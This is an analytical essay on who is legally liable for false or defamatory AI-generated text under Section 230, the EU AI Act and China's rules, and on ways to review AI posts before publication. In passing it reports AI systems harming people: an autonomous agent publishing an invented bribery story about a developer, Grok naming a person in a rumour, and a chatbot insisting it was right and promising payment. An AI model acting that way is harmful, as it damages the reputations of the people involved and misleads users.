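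Seeborg had evidence of how the tool behaves from a Reuters journalist, who had told it that he wanted an ad asking whether people were interested in making 10% a week. Some of the ads it produced asked exactly that, but others promised an escape from living paycheck to paycheck through a "proven system", words the journalist had not written. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the scammers' ads without their input, "but that language is still the creation of Meta", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). He relied partly on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), in which another judge of the same court had let a businessman sue over scam ads that impersonated him.

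On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about similar fraud. Those plaintiffs had complained only that Meta's algorithms spread the ads, and he held that Section 230 protects a company that distributes what scammers wrote. His two rulings distinguish distributing a false statement from writing part of it.

*Bouck* is weaker authority than its reasoning suggests. Seeborg assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and the claims were for negligence and aiding fraud, not defamation. On 11 June he dismissed the case anyway. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the argument that defeated Section 230 also defeated the claims. If Meta itself made the false statements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such class actions under state law. Another judge dismissed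 two similar cases in July for the same reason. A defamation plaintiff would not face this obstacle.

Meta also argued that it had not known what was in the ads because software had reviewed them. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to screen ads with software and could not use that choice to claim ignorance. Goldman's blog carries the objection that he skipped the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. If other judges adopted Seeborg's view, public figures would find it easier to prove actual malice against a company that uses software to check its AI's posts.

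### Three ways an AI's words reach the public

If the man who asked a chatbot about the accountant copies its reply into a neighbourhood forum, the forum is immune because he supplied the text. Under *Zeran*, it stays immune after the accountant complains. Villanueva considers a platform's defense strongest in cases like this, where a user brings in AI material from an outside tool.

The man himself has a less obvious defense. Section 230 protects users as well as providers, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had reposted someone else's article was immune. He could argue that the AI company provided the sentence and he only passed it on. That argument is reasonable if he asked an innocent question and copied the whole answer, but it would not cover anything he added. In October 2025 a federal court in Missouri refused to protect a state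 senator, Richard Brattin, who had reposted a false claim about a gunman's identity and added his own call to close the border. According to Goldman's blog, the legal claim against him should still have failed because his addition was not false in itself.

When an agent posts on a host unconnected with it, as MJ Rathbun did on GitHub, the host's claim to immunity is almost as strong. The author might be the operator, the company whose model composed the text, or both, but it isn't GitHub. The agent itself is unlikely to be the "other" provider, since the statute defines a provider as a person or entity. The Ninth Circuit has called an AI assistant a tool and not a person, though under a different law.

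The operator could claim to be a user of GitHub who passed on text from a company's model, while the company could say that the operator's instructions produced the article. The words "in whole or in part" make it hard for both arguments to succeed, because two parties can each be responsible for the same sentence. But under the *Roommates.com* test, responsibility depends on who contributed to the unlawful part. An operator who told an agent to fix code and write a friendly blog could say that he contributed nothing to an invented bribery story. If a court agreed, Section 230 would protect the operator, who gave the agent its public account, and leave the developer open to liability. That is nearly the reverse of the Hamburg court's approach in *Campact*. A judge might well avoid that result by holding that someone who sets up a machine to write for him has helped to develop whatever it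 writes.

Grok's posts on X are the hardest to fit within the statute, because one corporate group both generates and hosts them. Villanueva accepts that X could claim to offer a neutral tool if Grok only restated a question or pointed to other people's reporting. He thinks the claim weakens once Grok gives its own verdict, and he regards *Henderson* as the better comparison. Users had spread the rumour in the Capriglione reply, but Grok apparently supplied the name, which the post it was answering had left out. If Grok had quoted a user who named him, xAI could have argued with some force that the accusation was the user's.

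X could also make the technical argument that xAI, which makes Grok, is "another" provider because it is a separate legal entity from the company that runs X. That might protect X but not xAI, and a court would have to be willing to ignore how closely the two companies work together. Using AI only to moderate other people's posts is much safer. According to Crowell & Moring, a California judge found in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a platform did not lose its protection by doing so.

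### How much of the output belongs to the user

Lawyers who favour immunity point to the user's prompt. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue that the content depends on what the user puts in and that a generative tool works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* summarises two writers who reach similar conclusions. Louis Shaheen thinks the statute's wording shields AI companies because their output stems from other people's prompts, although he considers the result harmful and would require the companies to take precautions first. Veronica Arias argues that an AI company cannot be the speaker because all the content ultimately comes from third parties.

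Christopher Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, disagrees. He told the Washington Post in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content challenged as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (quoted in Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Baughman agrees with him about the text of the statute, and she and Volokh reject the argument from training data. People also learn their words and phrases from others, and nobody thinks this excuses them when they arrange the words into a libel. Jess Miers, a law professor, considers AI companies at least partial creators of the output because they control their models tightly and the output reflects their editorial choices.

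The argument that the user's prompt supplies the content works in some cases but not others. A user who asks for a post saying that a named accountant stole from her clients has supplied the libel, and the model has added little beyond the wording. But when Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link, it produced an accusation against Mark Walters, whom Riehl had not mentioned. Cases like *Bouck* fall in between, because the scammers brought the fraudulent idea and the AI added new false promises. The argument fails almost completely when an agent posts unasked, because its only instructions come from the operator.

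Volokh's most persuasive argument is that immunity for AI companies would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". When someone libels a person on Facebook, Section 230 protects Meta, but the victim can sue the author. If the statute also protected an AI company, there might be no author to sue. The argument does not support liability in every case, because the victim could still sue a user who deliberately prompted the libel.

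Supporters of immunity also worry about how companies would respond to the threat of lawsuits. Brown expects that some, especially smaller ones, would find the legal risk too great, and that consumers would lose useful tools. She opposes excluding all generative AI from Section 230 and would let courts decide case by case. Miers sees little reason to hold a company liable when it has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them. She wants a new immunity written for AI, which seems a better fit than stretching the words "provided by another". The worry about losing useful answers is weaker for an account that posts without being asked, as with the actual malice rule.

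### Gorsuch's aside and the dispute over TikTok

The Supreme Court has touched on the question only at oral argument, in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of a student whom terrorists murdered in Paris had sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. At the February 2023 hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content, "and that is not protected". He then asked the lawyers to assume this was right so he could ask about recommendations. The Court decided the case that May without interpreting Section 230.

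His verbs come from the statute's definition of an online service, so Google could argue that an AI Overview only digests web pages and is protected under his distinction. But the definition determines who may use the defense. It does not make a summary someone else's information, and after *Henderson* a digest that introduces an error is unlikely to be protected.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit went further than a court would need to go to deny Section 230 immunity for generated text. A ten-year-old girl died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", which TikTok had shown her in its personalized feed. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover them, even though other users had made the videos. It drew on a Supreme Court decision from earlier that year that treated the way platforms arrange their feeds as editorial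 expression.

Other courts disagree. Quinn Emanuel cites two 2025 decisions: the Fourth Circuit's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms*, which the Supreme Court declined to review, and *Patterson v. Meta Platforms*, in which a New York appeals court held that recommendation algorithms are protected editorial functions. The New York court warned that the opposite rule would expose platforms to practically unlimited liability for their users' posts. The objection is strong because publishers choose what to print and where to put it, and Section 230 protects publishers of other people's words.

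An AI company gains little from this disagreement. If *Anderson* is right, a platform that composes a sentence has an even weaker claim to protection than one that recommends a video. Even if *Anderson* is wrong and a platform can rank other people's posts without losing immunity, it still has to show that someone else provided the text it generated. The dispute matters more to hosts that promote an outside agent's libel to a large audience. It also exposes a conflict between two defenses for AI companies. A company that claims its model's output as its own speech under the First Amendment will struggle to argue under Section 230 that someone else provided it. That may be one reason Google did not raise Section 230 against Starbuck.

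### St. Clair v. xAI

A lawsuit over Grok's images could force a court to decide the question. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. She alleges that Grok altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked, and that xAI did not take the images down when she asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

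Her complaint argues, according to The Verge, that Section 230 should not protect xAI because "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation." It also alleges that Grok's design is unreasonably dangerous, a claim that may not require treating xAI as a publisher. xAI could answer that users uploaded the photographs and asked for the images. Under *Roommates.com*, it would then have to explain why making the nude image did not materially contribute to what made it unlawful.

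So far the two sides have mainly fought over where to hold the case. It moved quickly to federal court in New York. Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026) reports that xAI sued St. Clair in Texas the same day, accusing her of breaking its terms of service by suing in New York, and that she called this "jurisdictional bullying". xAI was still defending its Texas suit in August, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. No ruling on Section 230 was publicly known by early December. In a separate case, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California federal judge refused in September to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women over Grok deepfakes.

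### Losing early now costs more

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit changed what happens after a court rejects a company's Section 230 defense. Meta was facing thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram harm young people. The trial judge had accepted its Section 230 defense for some claims and rejected it for others, and Meta appealed immediately. Normally a party must wait until the case is over to appeal, but courts make an exception for a few rights that would be lost by going to trial, including some defendants' right not to be sued.

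In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that Section 230 "provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit". She noted that Congress has granted immunity from suit in plain words elsewhere but did not do so in Section 230. Only the Tenth Circuit had squarely ruled on this question before, in 2016, and it reached the same answer. The Ninth Circuit panel dismissed the appeal without deciding whether the trial judge had applied Section 230 correctly.

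Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that early dismissal is the whole value of the statute, because a website that has to pay for years of litigation before it can correct a judge's mistake will delete lawful posts to avoid being sued. The *Roommates.com* judges had warned of "death by ten thousand duck-bites", and EFF, a digital rights group, adds that they wanted to protect websites from "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as from liability. Their warning has some force, since Roommates.com did not win until 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.

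Techdirt's fear is somewhat overstated. Judges can still dismiss a case at the start, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*, and a trial judge can permit an early appeal, although Meta asked for one and did not get it. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), from a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, stresses that companies can still appeal once the trial court has finished.

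The ruling will probably hurt AI companies more than ordinary hosts. A forum can usually show from the complaint alone that a user wrote the post. How much a model added to its prompt and sources is often a question of fact, as it was in *Bouck*, so a judge may not be able to answer it until the company hands over its logs. Google can afford that, but a hobbyist running an agent or a small firm selling one might settle a weak claim to avoid the expense. The ruling governs only federal courts in the western states. Wolf River's case is now back in a Minnesota state court and follows that state's rules on appeals.

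### Bills in Congress

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed Section 230 protection against claims over an online service's own use or provision of generative AI. xAI could not have invoked Section 230 for Grok's posts, but GitHub would have kept its protection for an article by an outside agent. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill with an objection, according to Fortune (2025), and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

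The Sunset Section 230 Act of December 2025 would end the protection for everyone. As of early December 2026, it was not publicly known to have passed either chamber, and it too will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January. Repeal would make little difference to xAI if judges already regard Grok's posts as the company's own, but it would matter far more to hosts. Scott Shambaugh, for example, asked GitHub to preserve as a public record the account that had attacked him online. Without Section 230, courts would probably return to the bookseller's rule from *Cubby*, under which a host that knowingly kept a defamatory article up could be liable for it.

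## Rules in the EU and China that assign responsibility for AI text

The European Union and China have written rules specifically for AI text, while American judges are trying to apply a 1996 statute to it. The EU's AI Act requires a label on certain AI-written text unless a human has checked it and somebody takes responsibility for publishing it. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, make the company that offers the AI responsible for its output.

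### A label or an editor

Article 50(4) of the AI Act covers text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest", as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces it. Whoever uses an AI system to write or alter such text must disclose that AI did so. They need not do so if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (A separate exception covers uses that the law authorizes for fighting crime.)

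The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but not this one, according to the law firm COBALT. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave companies that make generative AI four extra months to meet a separate duty to put a machine-readable mark in its output. The extension covered only systems already on the market and ended on 2 December. A web page about the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* can be read as extending the deadline for labels too, but the amending law does not support that reading. Text published before 2 August needs no label, but text that an AI wrote before then and somebody published later does.

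In draft guidelines that it approved on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explained how it reads each condition. It wrote in the accompanying communication (European Commission, 2026) that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. The EU's Court of Justice may still read the Act differently.

The duty falls on the "deployer", meaning a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, usually the operator of the account. A deployer decides what the system is for and how to use it, but does not need technical control over it. A newspaper that posts text from another company's model is therefore a deployer, but its journalists are not separately responsible. A platform that only carries other people's AI text is not a deployer. A deployer outside the EU has the duty if it foresees that the system's output will reach people there.

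Individuals have no obligations when they use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. The Commission treats an activity as professional if it brings in money regularly or has some other link to the person's work. If MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent as a hobby, they probably would not have had to label its text even if the rule had already applied in February. The exemption spares individuals some paperwork, but it also covers anonymous hobbyists, who can be very hard to trace.

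The Commission counts text as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people could read it. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it is therefore not published, although that one reader would be enough for publication in defamation law.

The text must also be meant to convey knowledge, opinions or facts on a matter of public interest. The Commission interprets this broadly to include politics, public services, the courts, health and consumer safety, along with scientific or cultural developments that people might reasonably debate. This covers a weather service's AI-written storm warning on social media but not an AI-written fantasy novel. A post falsely accusing our accountant of theft is harder to classify. It concerns a crime, but one private person's alleged theft may not merit public debate, in which case the post needs no label.

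### What kind of review removes the label

The Commission describes human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. Spell-checking, automated review, and quick approval without engaging with the content are not enough.

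xAI's promised hate speech filter would therefore not have removed the duty to label, however well it worked. Nor is it enough to have an editorial policy, as Ars Technica did, if nobody applies it. If an AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the text needs a label again.

Whoever holds editorial responsibility bears ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The Commission wants their name and contact details to be easy to find, for instance in a website's legal notice.

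The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June, adds some practical detail. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that companies that sign it commit to policies for human review or editorial control before publication. News organizations can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Signing is voluntary and adds no duties, but companies that do not sign can expect more questions from regulators about how they comply.

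### An account that posts about a mayoral election

Suppose a local news company in an EU country sets up an AI account to cover the race for mayor. The AI reads council papers and posts several times a day without anyone's approval. One day it falsely reports that a candidate paid a fine for taking bribes.

If nobody reviews the posts, each one needs a label that readers can see when they first come across it. The company, not the social network, must provide the label, even if it rents the model from somebody else. A line in the account's terms of use would not be enough. A proper label satisfies Article 50(4), but voters can still see the false accusation against the candidate.

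The posts need no label if an editor who knows local politics reads each one, checks its claims against the records and can reject it, and the company publicly accepts editorial responsibility. The editor would probably have caught the bribery story by looking for a court record. But a label is required again if she only skims the posts for typos, or if the AI shortens an approved post in a way that changes its meaning.

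An editor can also check carefully and still be wrong. The false story then appears without a label, and readers may trust it more than if it had one. The candidate does benefit, because a company that relies on the exception has publicly accepted responsibility for the text. A German court would hardly need to ask whether the company had adopted the statement as its own. An American plaintiff could question the editor about what she knew, which nobody can do when software posts alone.

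If the company neither labels nor reviews the text, the candidate can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small business, but none of it goes to her. The Commission also says that a label should not affect whether the content is illegal, so the company could not defend the accusation by showing that it complied with Article 50(4).

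### Grok and systemic risk

On the Commission's reading, Article 50(4) covers @grok's replies about politics, and xAI is probably the deployer. A related rule requires chatbots to identify themselves unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. Article 50(4) has no such exception for published text, so it is uncertain whether the account's name is enough of a label.

X also has duties under the Digital Services Act, whose protection for hosts did not help Google in Munich. The Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to identify and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections and public debate. The Commission enforces these duties itself and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

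In early January 2026, when users were using Grok to undress people in photographs, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings to establish whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions in the EU. The Commission was concerned mainly with manipulated sexual images. It also considered that X had to send it a risk assessment before introducing the functions. It extended an older investigation to cover X's use of a Grok-based system to choose what users see.

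The duty to assess risk applies to a feature as a whole, so a platform can meet it without checking every post. One false sentence about Campact's funding would hardly be a systemic risk, but a tendency to fabricate claims about political groups' funding might be, especially before an election. A regulator could ask whether X had tested for that tendency.

The Digital Omnibus also made the Commission responsible for supervising, under the AI Act, AI that is part of a very large platform. That supervision starts from the risk assessments under the Digital Services Act. The Commission should therefore be able to examine @grok's labels and risks together. If a hobbyist connects a model to an X account, a national authority would normally oversee any labels.

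The EU's Omnibus bans AI systems from the market if they foreseeably and repeatedly produce intimate images of people without their consent and their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. The AI Act has no comparable ban on systems that produce false statements about people.

### China makes the provider a producer

Article 9 of the Interim Measures holds a company that offers generative AI to the public responsible as a "producer of online information content". The term comes from Chinese rules of 2020, which distinguish people who make or post content from the platforms that carry it. Those rules forbid producers to make illegal content, including defamation. An AI company in China therefore can't easily claim to be a platform that only carries its users' words, as American companies may still try to do under Section 230.

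The Measures also treat a company as a provider if it offers its model through a programming interface. Someone who only runs an account that uses another company's model may not be a provider, but they would probably still be a producer under the 2020 rules because they post the content.

Courts have had to decide what this responsibility means when the AI is wrong. In the Hangzhou Internet Court's best-known case on the subject, a user complained that a chatbot's answer was false. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the chatbot insisted that it was right, "promised" 100,000 yuan if it was not, and invited the user to sue in that court. The user sued for 9,999 yuan (about $1,400), the Chinese business site Huxiu reports.

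The judges dismissed the claim. They treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so the user had to show fault and harm, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. They found the company had taken reasonable care because it used accuracy measures common in the industry and warned users about mistakes (CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026)). The chatbot's promise of compensation did not bind the company. CTILS dates the decision to December 2025 and Gowling WLG to January 2026. Neither side appealed.

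Judge Cason had also relied on industry practice and warnings in *Walters*, but the Hangzhou case was not about defamation. The complaint came from the person who had asked the question, and nobody else's reputation was involved.

The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court held an AI provider liable on appeal for false output that had damaged a person's reputation. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports that the judges did not impose strict liability. Gowling WLG describes the Chinese approach as strict on illegal content and "pragmatic on accuracy". The two outcomes are compatible because a wrong answer to a question is only inaccurate, whereas a false accusation against a named person can be illegal content. In both kinds of case, Article 9 establishes who is responsible for the text, and the courts still ask whether that company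 took enough care.

### How the two designs compare

China's rule applies to the company that supplies the AI, while the EU's applies to whoever uses it to publish. For @grok, both are companies in the same corporate group. For an agent like MJ Rathbun, China's Article 9 would apply to the companies whose models wrote the agent's article, if they offered those models to the public in China. Under the EU's Article 50(4), the responsible party would be the operator, who would probably be exempt as a hobbyist.

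I doubt the EU's exception for reviewed text will lead to much new reviewing. A label costs almost nothing, while an editor who checks facts needs a salary, so an account that posts a hundred times a day will use the label. The exception is worth most to newspapers, which don't want the label on their articles and already employ editors. But under the rule, a professional publisher can no longer lawfully post unreviewed AI text on public affairs and leave readers to assume that a person wrote it.

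Article 9 gives companies a stronger reason to prevent false statements, because a label does not relieve them of responsibility. (China has separately required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.) However, illegal content in China includes much political criticism as well as defamation. A company responsible for whatever its model writes has reason to suppress both, and the easiest way is to make the model avoid sensitive subjects altogether.

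Neither rule provides compensation for a person whom an AI has defamed. In the EU, that person would have to sue under national law, as Campact did, and in China under the Civil Code's protection of reputation. Either way, the person would need to know whom to sue, but a label under Article 50(4) has to disclose only that AI wrote the text. A label on the article about Scott Shambaugh would have told readers that software wrote it, which the agent had never hidden, but not who had started the software.

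## Review before posting: what the cases ask of developers and operators

So far in these cases, no court or statute requires a company to review its AI's writing before publication. Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest, but a company can label the output instead. Texas passed an AI law in June 2025 with fines of up to $200,000 per violation, but it targets certain intentional abuses, such as deepfakes of real people, and does not explicitly cover defamation, according to The Daily Record. In *Starbuck*, Adams considered what Google did after it received the activist's letters, not whether anyone should have read the outputs first.

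Operators risk losing a lawsuit over a post that nobody checked. The Daily Record suggests that publishing an unverified AI statement about a private person could amount to negligence. The attorney Bernard Rhodes compares this to reprinting wire stories. A newspaper may reprint an Associated Press story if it has no reason to doubt it, but he thinks it unclear whether people who rely on AI can use that defense, because the tools are notorious for making mistakes. An operator would find it especially awkward to claim it had no reason for doubt if the AI's developer warns about hallucinations.

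Complaints and court orders add to the pressure to review posts before publishing them. A company that has received a complaint may have to explain why the same falsehood appeared again. To obey the Hamburg order, xAI has to keep particular wording about Campact out of future posts, which it can hardly do without checking them first. American judges have traditionally refused to ban a libel in advance, though many will now forbid someone to repeat a statement that a court has found defamatory.

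Consumer protection law may matter too. Villanueva notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, expects companies to have evidence for their claims about an AI tool's accuracy. An operator that advertises careful review of its posts would presumably have to do that review.

### How often AI answers are wrong

Tests of AI answers produce very different error rates, depending mainly on the questions. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from four assistants, according to the European Broadcasting Union's project page, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 20% contained major factual errors. In January, testers for NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tried ten false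 news claims on 11 chatbots, which repeated them more than 28% of the time. The company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

Those tests concentrated on news and disputed claims, where models do badly. The startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 factual questions for the New York Times and found that they were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports Google's objection that the question set contains errors and does not resemble real searches. The questions are also unusually tricky, so the error rate on everyday searches may be lower.

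Results from later in 2026 are mixed. In August, Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by foreign governments, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but that some gave outdated answers or changed their answers from one day to the next.

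These studies were not designed to count false accusations against named people, which are probably much rarer than wrong dates or stale figures. Full Fact's result still matters for anyone running a public account. If a model can get a question wrong one day and right the next, testing before launch can show how often the account makes mistakes, but only a check on each post can stop a particular false sentence.

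### Five ways to check, from most to least expensive

The most labor-intensive method is to have people approve every post. X does this for Community Notes, the short corrections that volunteers attach to other people's posts. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), the proposal behind the present system, proposed letting both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. X began admitting AI writers in September 2025. It shows a note to everyone only if raters who normally disagree both find it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that in practice this takes at least ten ratings.

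The raters do stop errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI-written note which assumed that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021, and which the raters kept from the public. In a three-month field test, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had their own AI program write 1,614 notes. X eventually showed 13.07% of them to the public, against 18.02% of the notes that people had written on the same posts. The AI notes tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher. (Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it is true.)

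This care makes X's notes slower and limits how many posts get one. X's in-house program, which writes about half of the notes that the public sees, got a note approved on only 8% to 10% of the posts for which it submitted one. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied posts from spring 2025 that users had asked Grok about. When one of these posts got an approved note, the note typically took 21 hours to appear. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), 84.4% of a more recent sample of such posts never received a note of any kind, and Grok, which X lets answer without human approval, gave about thirty answers for every post with a note on display.

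Approval also fails if the draft spreads without it. In October 2025 an AI program proposed a note stating that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. The video was new and the raters never approved the note, but screenshots of the note spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. Volunteers who read a draft are third parties under defamation law, so a false accusation in a draft may count as published before anybody approves it. Paid editors inside one company are safer, because some American courts don't treat communication among a company's staff as publication. But they make mistakes too, as Ars Technica's invented quotations showed.

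**Holding posts about people.** Most posts accuse nobody, so software can hold only the posts that make factual claims about identifiable people until a person has read them. Wikipedia does something similar for whole articles. Administrators of the English edition can apply "pending changes" to an article, often a biography of a living person, which hides edits by new or anonymous users from ordinary readers until a reviewer accepts them. On an AI account, a filter for claims about people would probably have held both the sentence about Campact's funding and the reply naming Giovanni Capriglione.

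It would miss some people whom a post identifies without naming, such as "the accountant next to the bakery". If the reader can't tell within a few minutes whether a stranger went to prison, the safe choice is not to post. Villanueva wants platforms to send viral claims about wars and disasters to a person in much the same way, but admits that such claims would be hard to recognize in real time.

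Software can also compare each claim with its source, which the Munich judges thought Google could have done. X's note-writing program does this for posts with pictures or video. One of its filters receives screenshots of the post and of every page the draft note cites. If the note states that a picture is out of context, the cited page must show the same picture in its original context. Drafts that fail get three more tries and must pass all three.

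Such a comparison catches accusations that appear in no source, like the invented lawsuit against Wolf River Electric, but misses errors copied from a bad page. It also raises many false alarms. Oumi found that the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct AI Overviews in February 2026, up from 37% in October, so a strict comparison would have held back more than half of the true answers in February. Oumi judged the support with an AI model, which also makes mistakes.

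Models are much worse at judging whether a claim is true when they aren't given reliable sources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that models relying on built-in knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and that web search helped unevenly. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand compared verdicts on 100 posts and found that the public Grok account agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, so human reviewers can also be wrong. Versions of Grok that developers can call directly came close to the human rate, which suggests that the public account's lower agreement was partly due to how X had set it up.

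**A delay** has few drawbacks but helps only if somebody uses the time. Live radio stations broadcast a few seconds late so that a producer can cut off a caller. X's program waits 45 minutes before making a second attempt at a note on some very recent posts, because users may add evidence in the meantime. Grok's public replies took a median of 59 seconds in the sample for *Fact-check?*. Many of the people asking could probably have waited longer, since Bobek and colleagues found that users who wanted a claim verified typically asked about six hours after it was posted. A delay suits breaking news, where the facts often become clearer within the hour. A delay alone doesn't help with an invented theft conviction, because the person who could disprove it hasn't seen it yet.

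The cheapest method is to correct a post after a complaint and block its repetition. X's program checks the ratings on its own notes every minute and deletes those rated poorly, sometimes after only three ratings. It also compares each new draft with its 100 most recent failed notes. An operator could handle complaints the same way, using a table of known falsehoods like the one Eugene Volokh proposes. That would have helped James Keene, who says that a false claim that he had received a life sentence reappeared after he complained, but it would not protect the first person harmed.

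A host can also vet the account instead of its posts. Wikipedia requires most bots to get approval for a specific task, usually after a trial run, and holds the operator responsible for the bot's edits. X tests a new AI note writer on its 50 most recent drafts, and at least 95% must contain working links. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to submit a note for rating. X then sets daily limits based on ratings. A note writer whose approved notes exceed its rejected ones by 10% of its total may write 50 a day, and one at 20% may write 500. These limits keep a bad note writer from producing thousands of false sentences, though a good one can still post a false sentence.

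### An invented account with 100,000 posts a day

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI account posts 100,000 times a day, 2% of its posts are about identifiable people, and 1 in 200 of those is false and damaging. That makes 2,000 posts about people each day, of which 10 are false and damaging.

A person who takes three minutes per post would need 100 hours to read all 2,000, a day's work for about 13 people. If software screens the posts first, catching 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, it holds 8 of the 10 harmful posts and about 100 harmless ones. One person can read those 108 in 5.4 hours, but 2 harmful posts a day get through.

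| Method | Posts read per day | Reading time | Harmful posts published |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Filter, then a person | about 108 | 5.4 hours | 2 |
| A person reads all posts about people | 2,000 | 100 hours | 0 |
| A person reads everything | 100,000 | 5,000 hours | 0 |

Real results would be worse than the table shows, because it assumes that the reader never makes a mistake and that the software always recognizes when a post is about a person. The reading time depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 56% of harmless posts, the rate that Oumi's test suggests for a strict comparison with sources, someone would have to read about 1,120 posts, which would take 56 hours. An operator would get more from reducing false alarms than from hiring faster readers.

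### Burden, probability and harm

A well-known American legal test for such choices comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner who doesn't take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or B < P × L.

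Suppose the reader in the example costs $40 an hour, so reading one post costs $2. An unfiltered post about a person has a 1 in 200 chance of being harmful, so reading it is worthwhile if the average harmful post does more than $400 of damage. About 1 in 13 of the posts that the filter holds are harmful, which lowers the threshold to about $27. Only 2 of the nearly 1,900 posts that it lets through are harmful, which raises the threshold to about $1,900.

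An operator with these numbers would look careless if it did not use at least the filter and one reader. The software costs money too, but far less than 100 hours of wages. Whether the operator should also read the rest is debatable. Most false posts probably do no measurable damage, but a few do a great deal. If one missed post in 80 cost somebody $150,000, the price of the contract Wolf River lost, reading all 2,000 would just about pay for itself.

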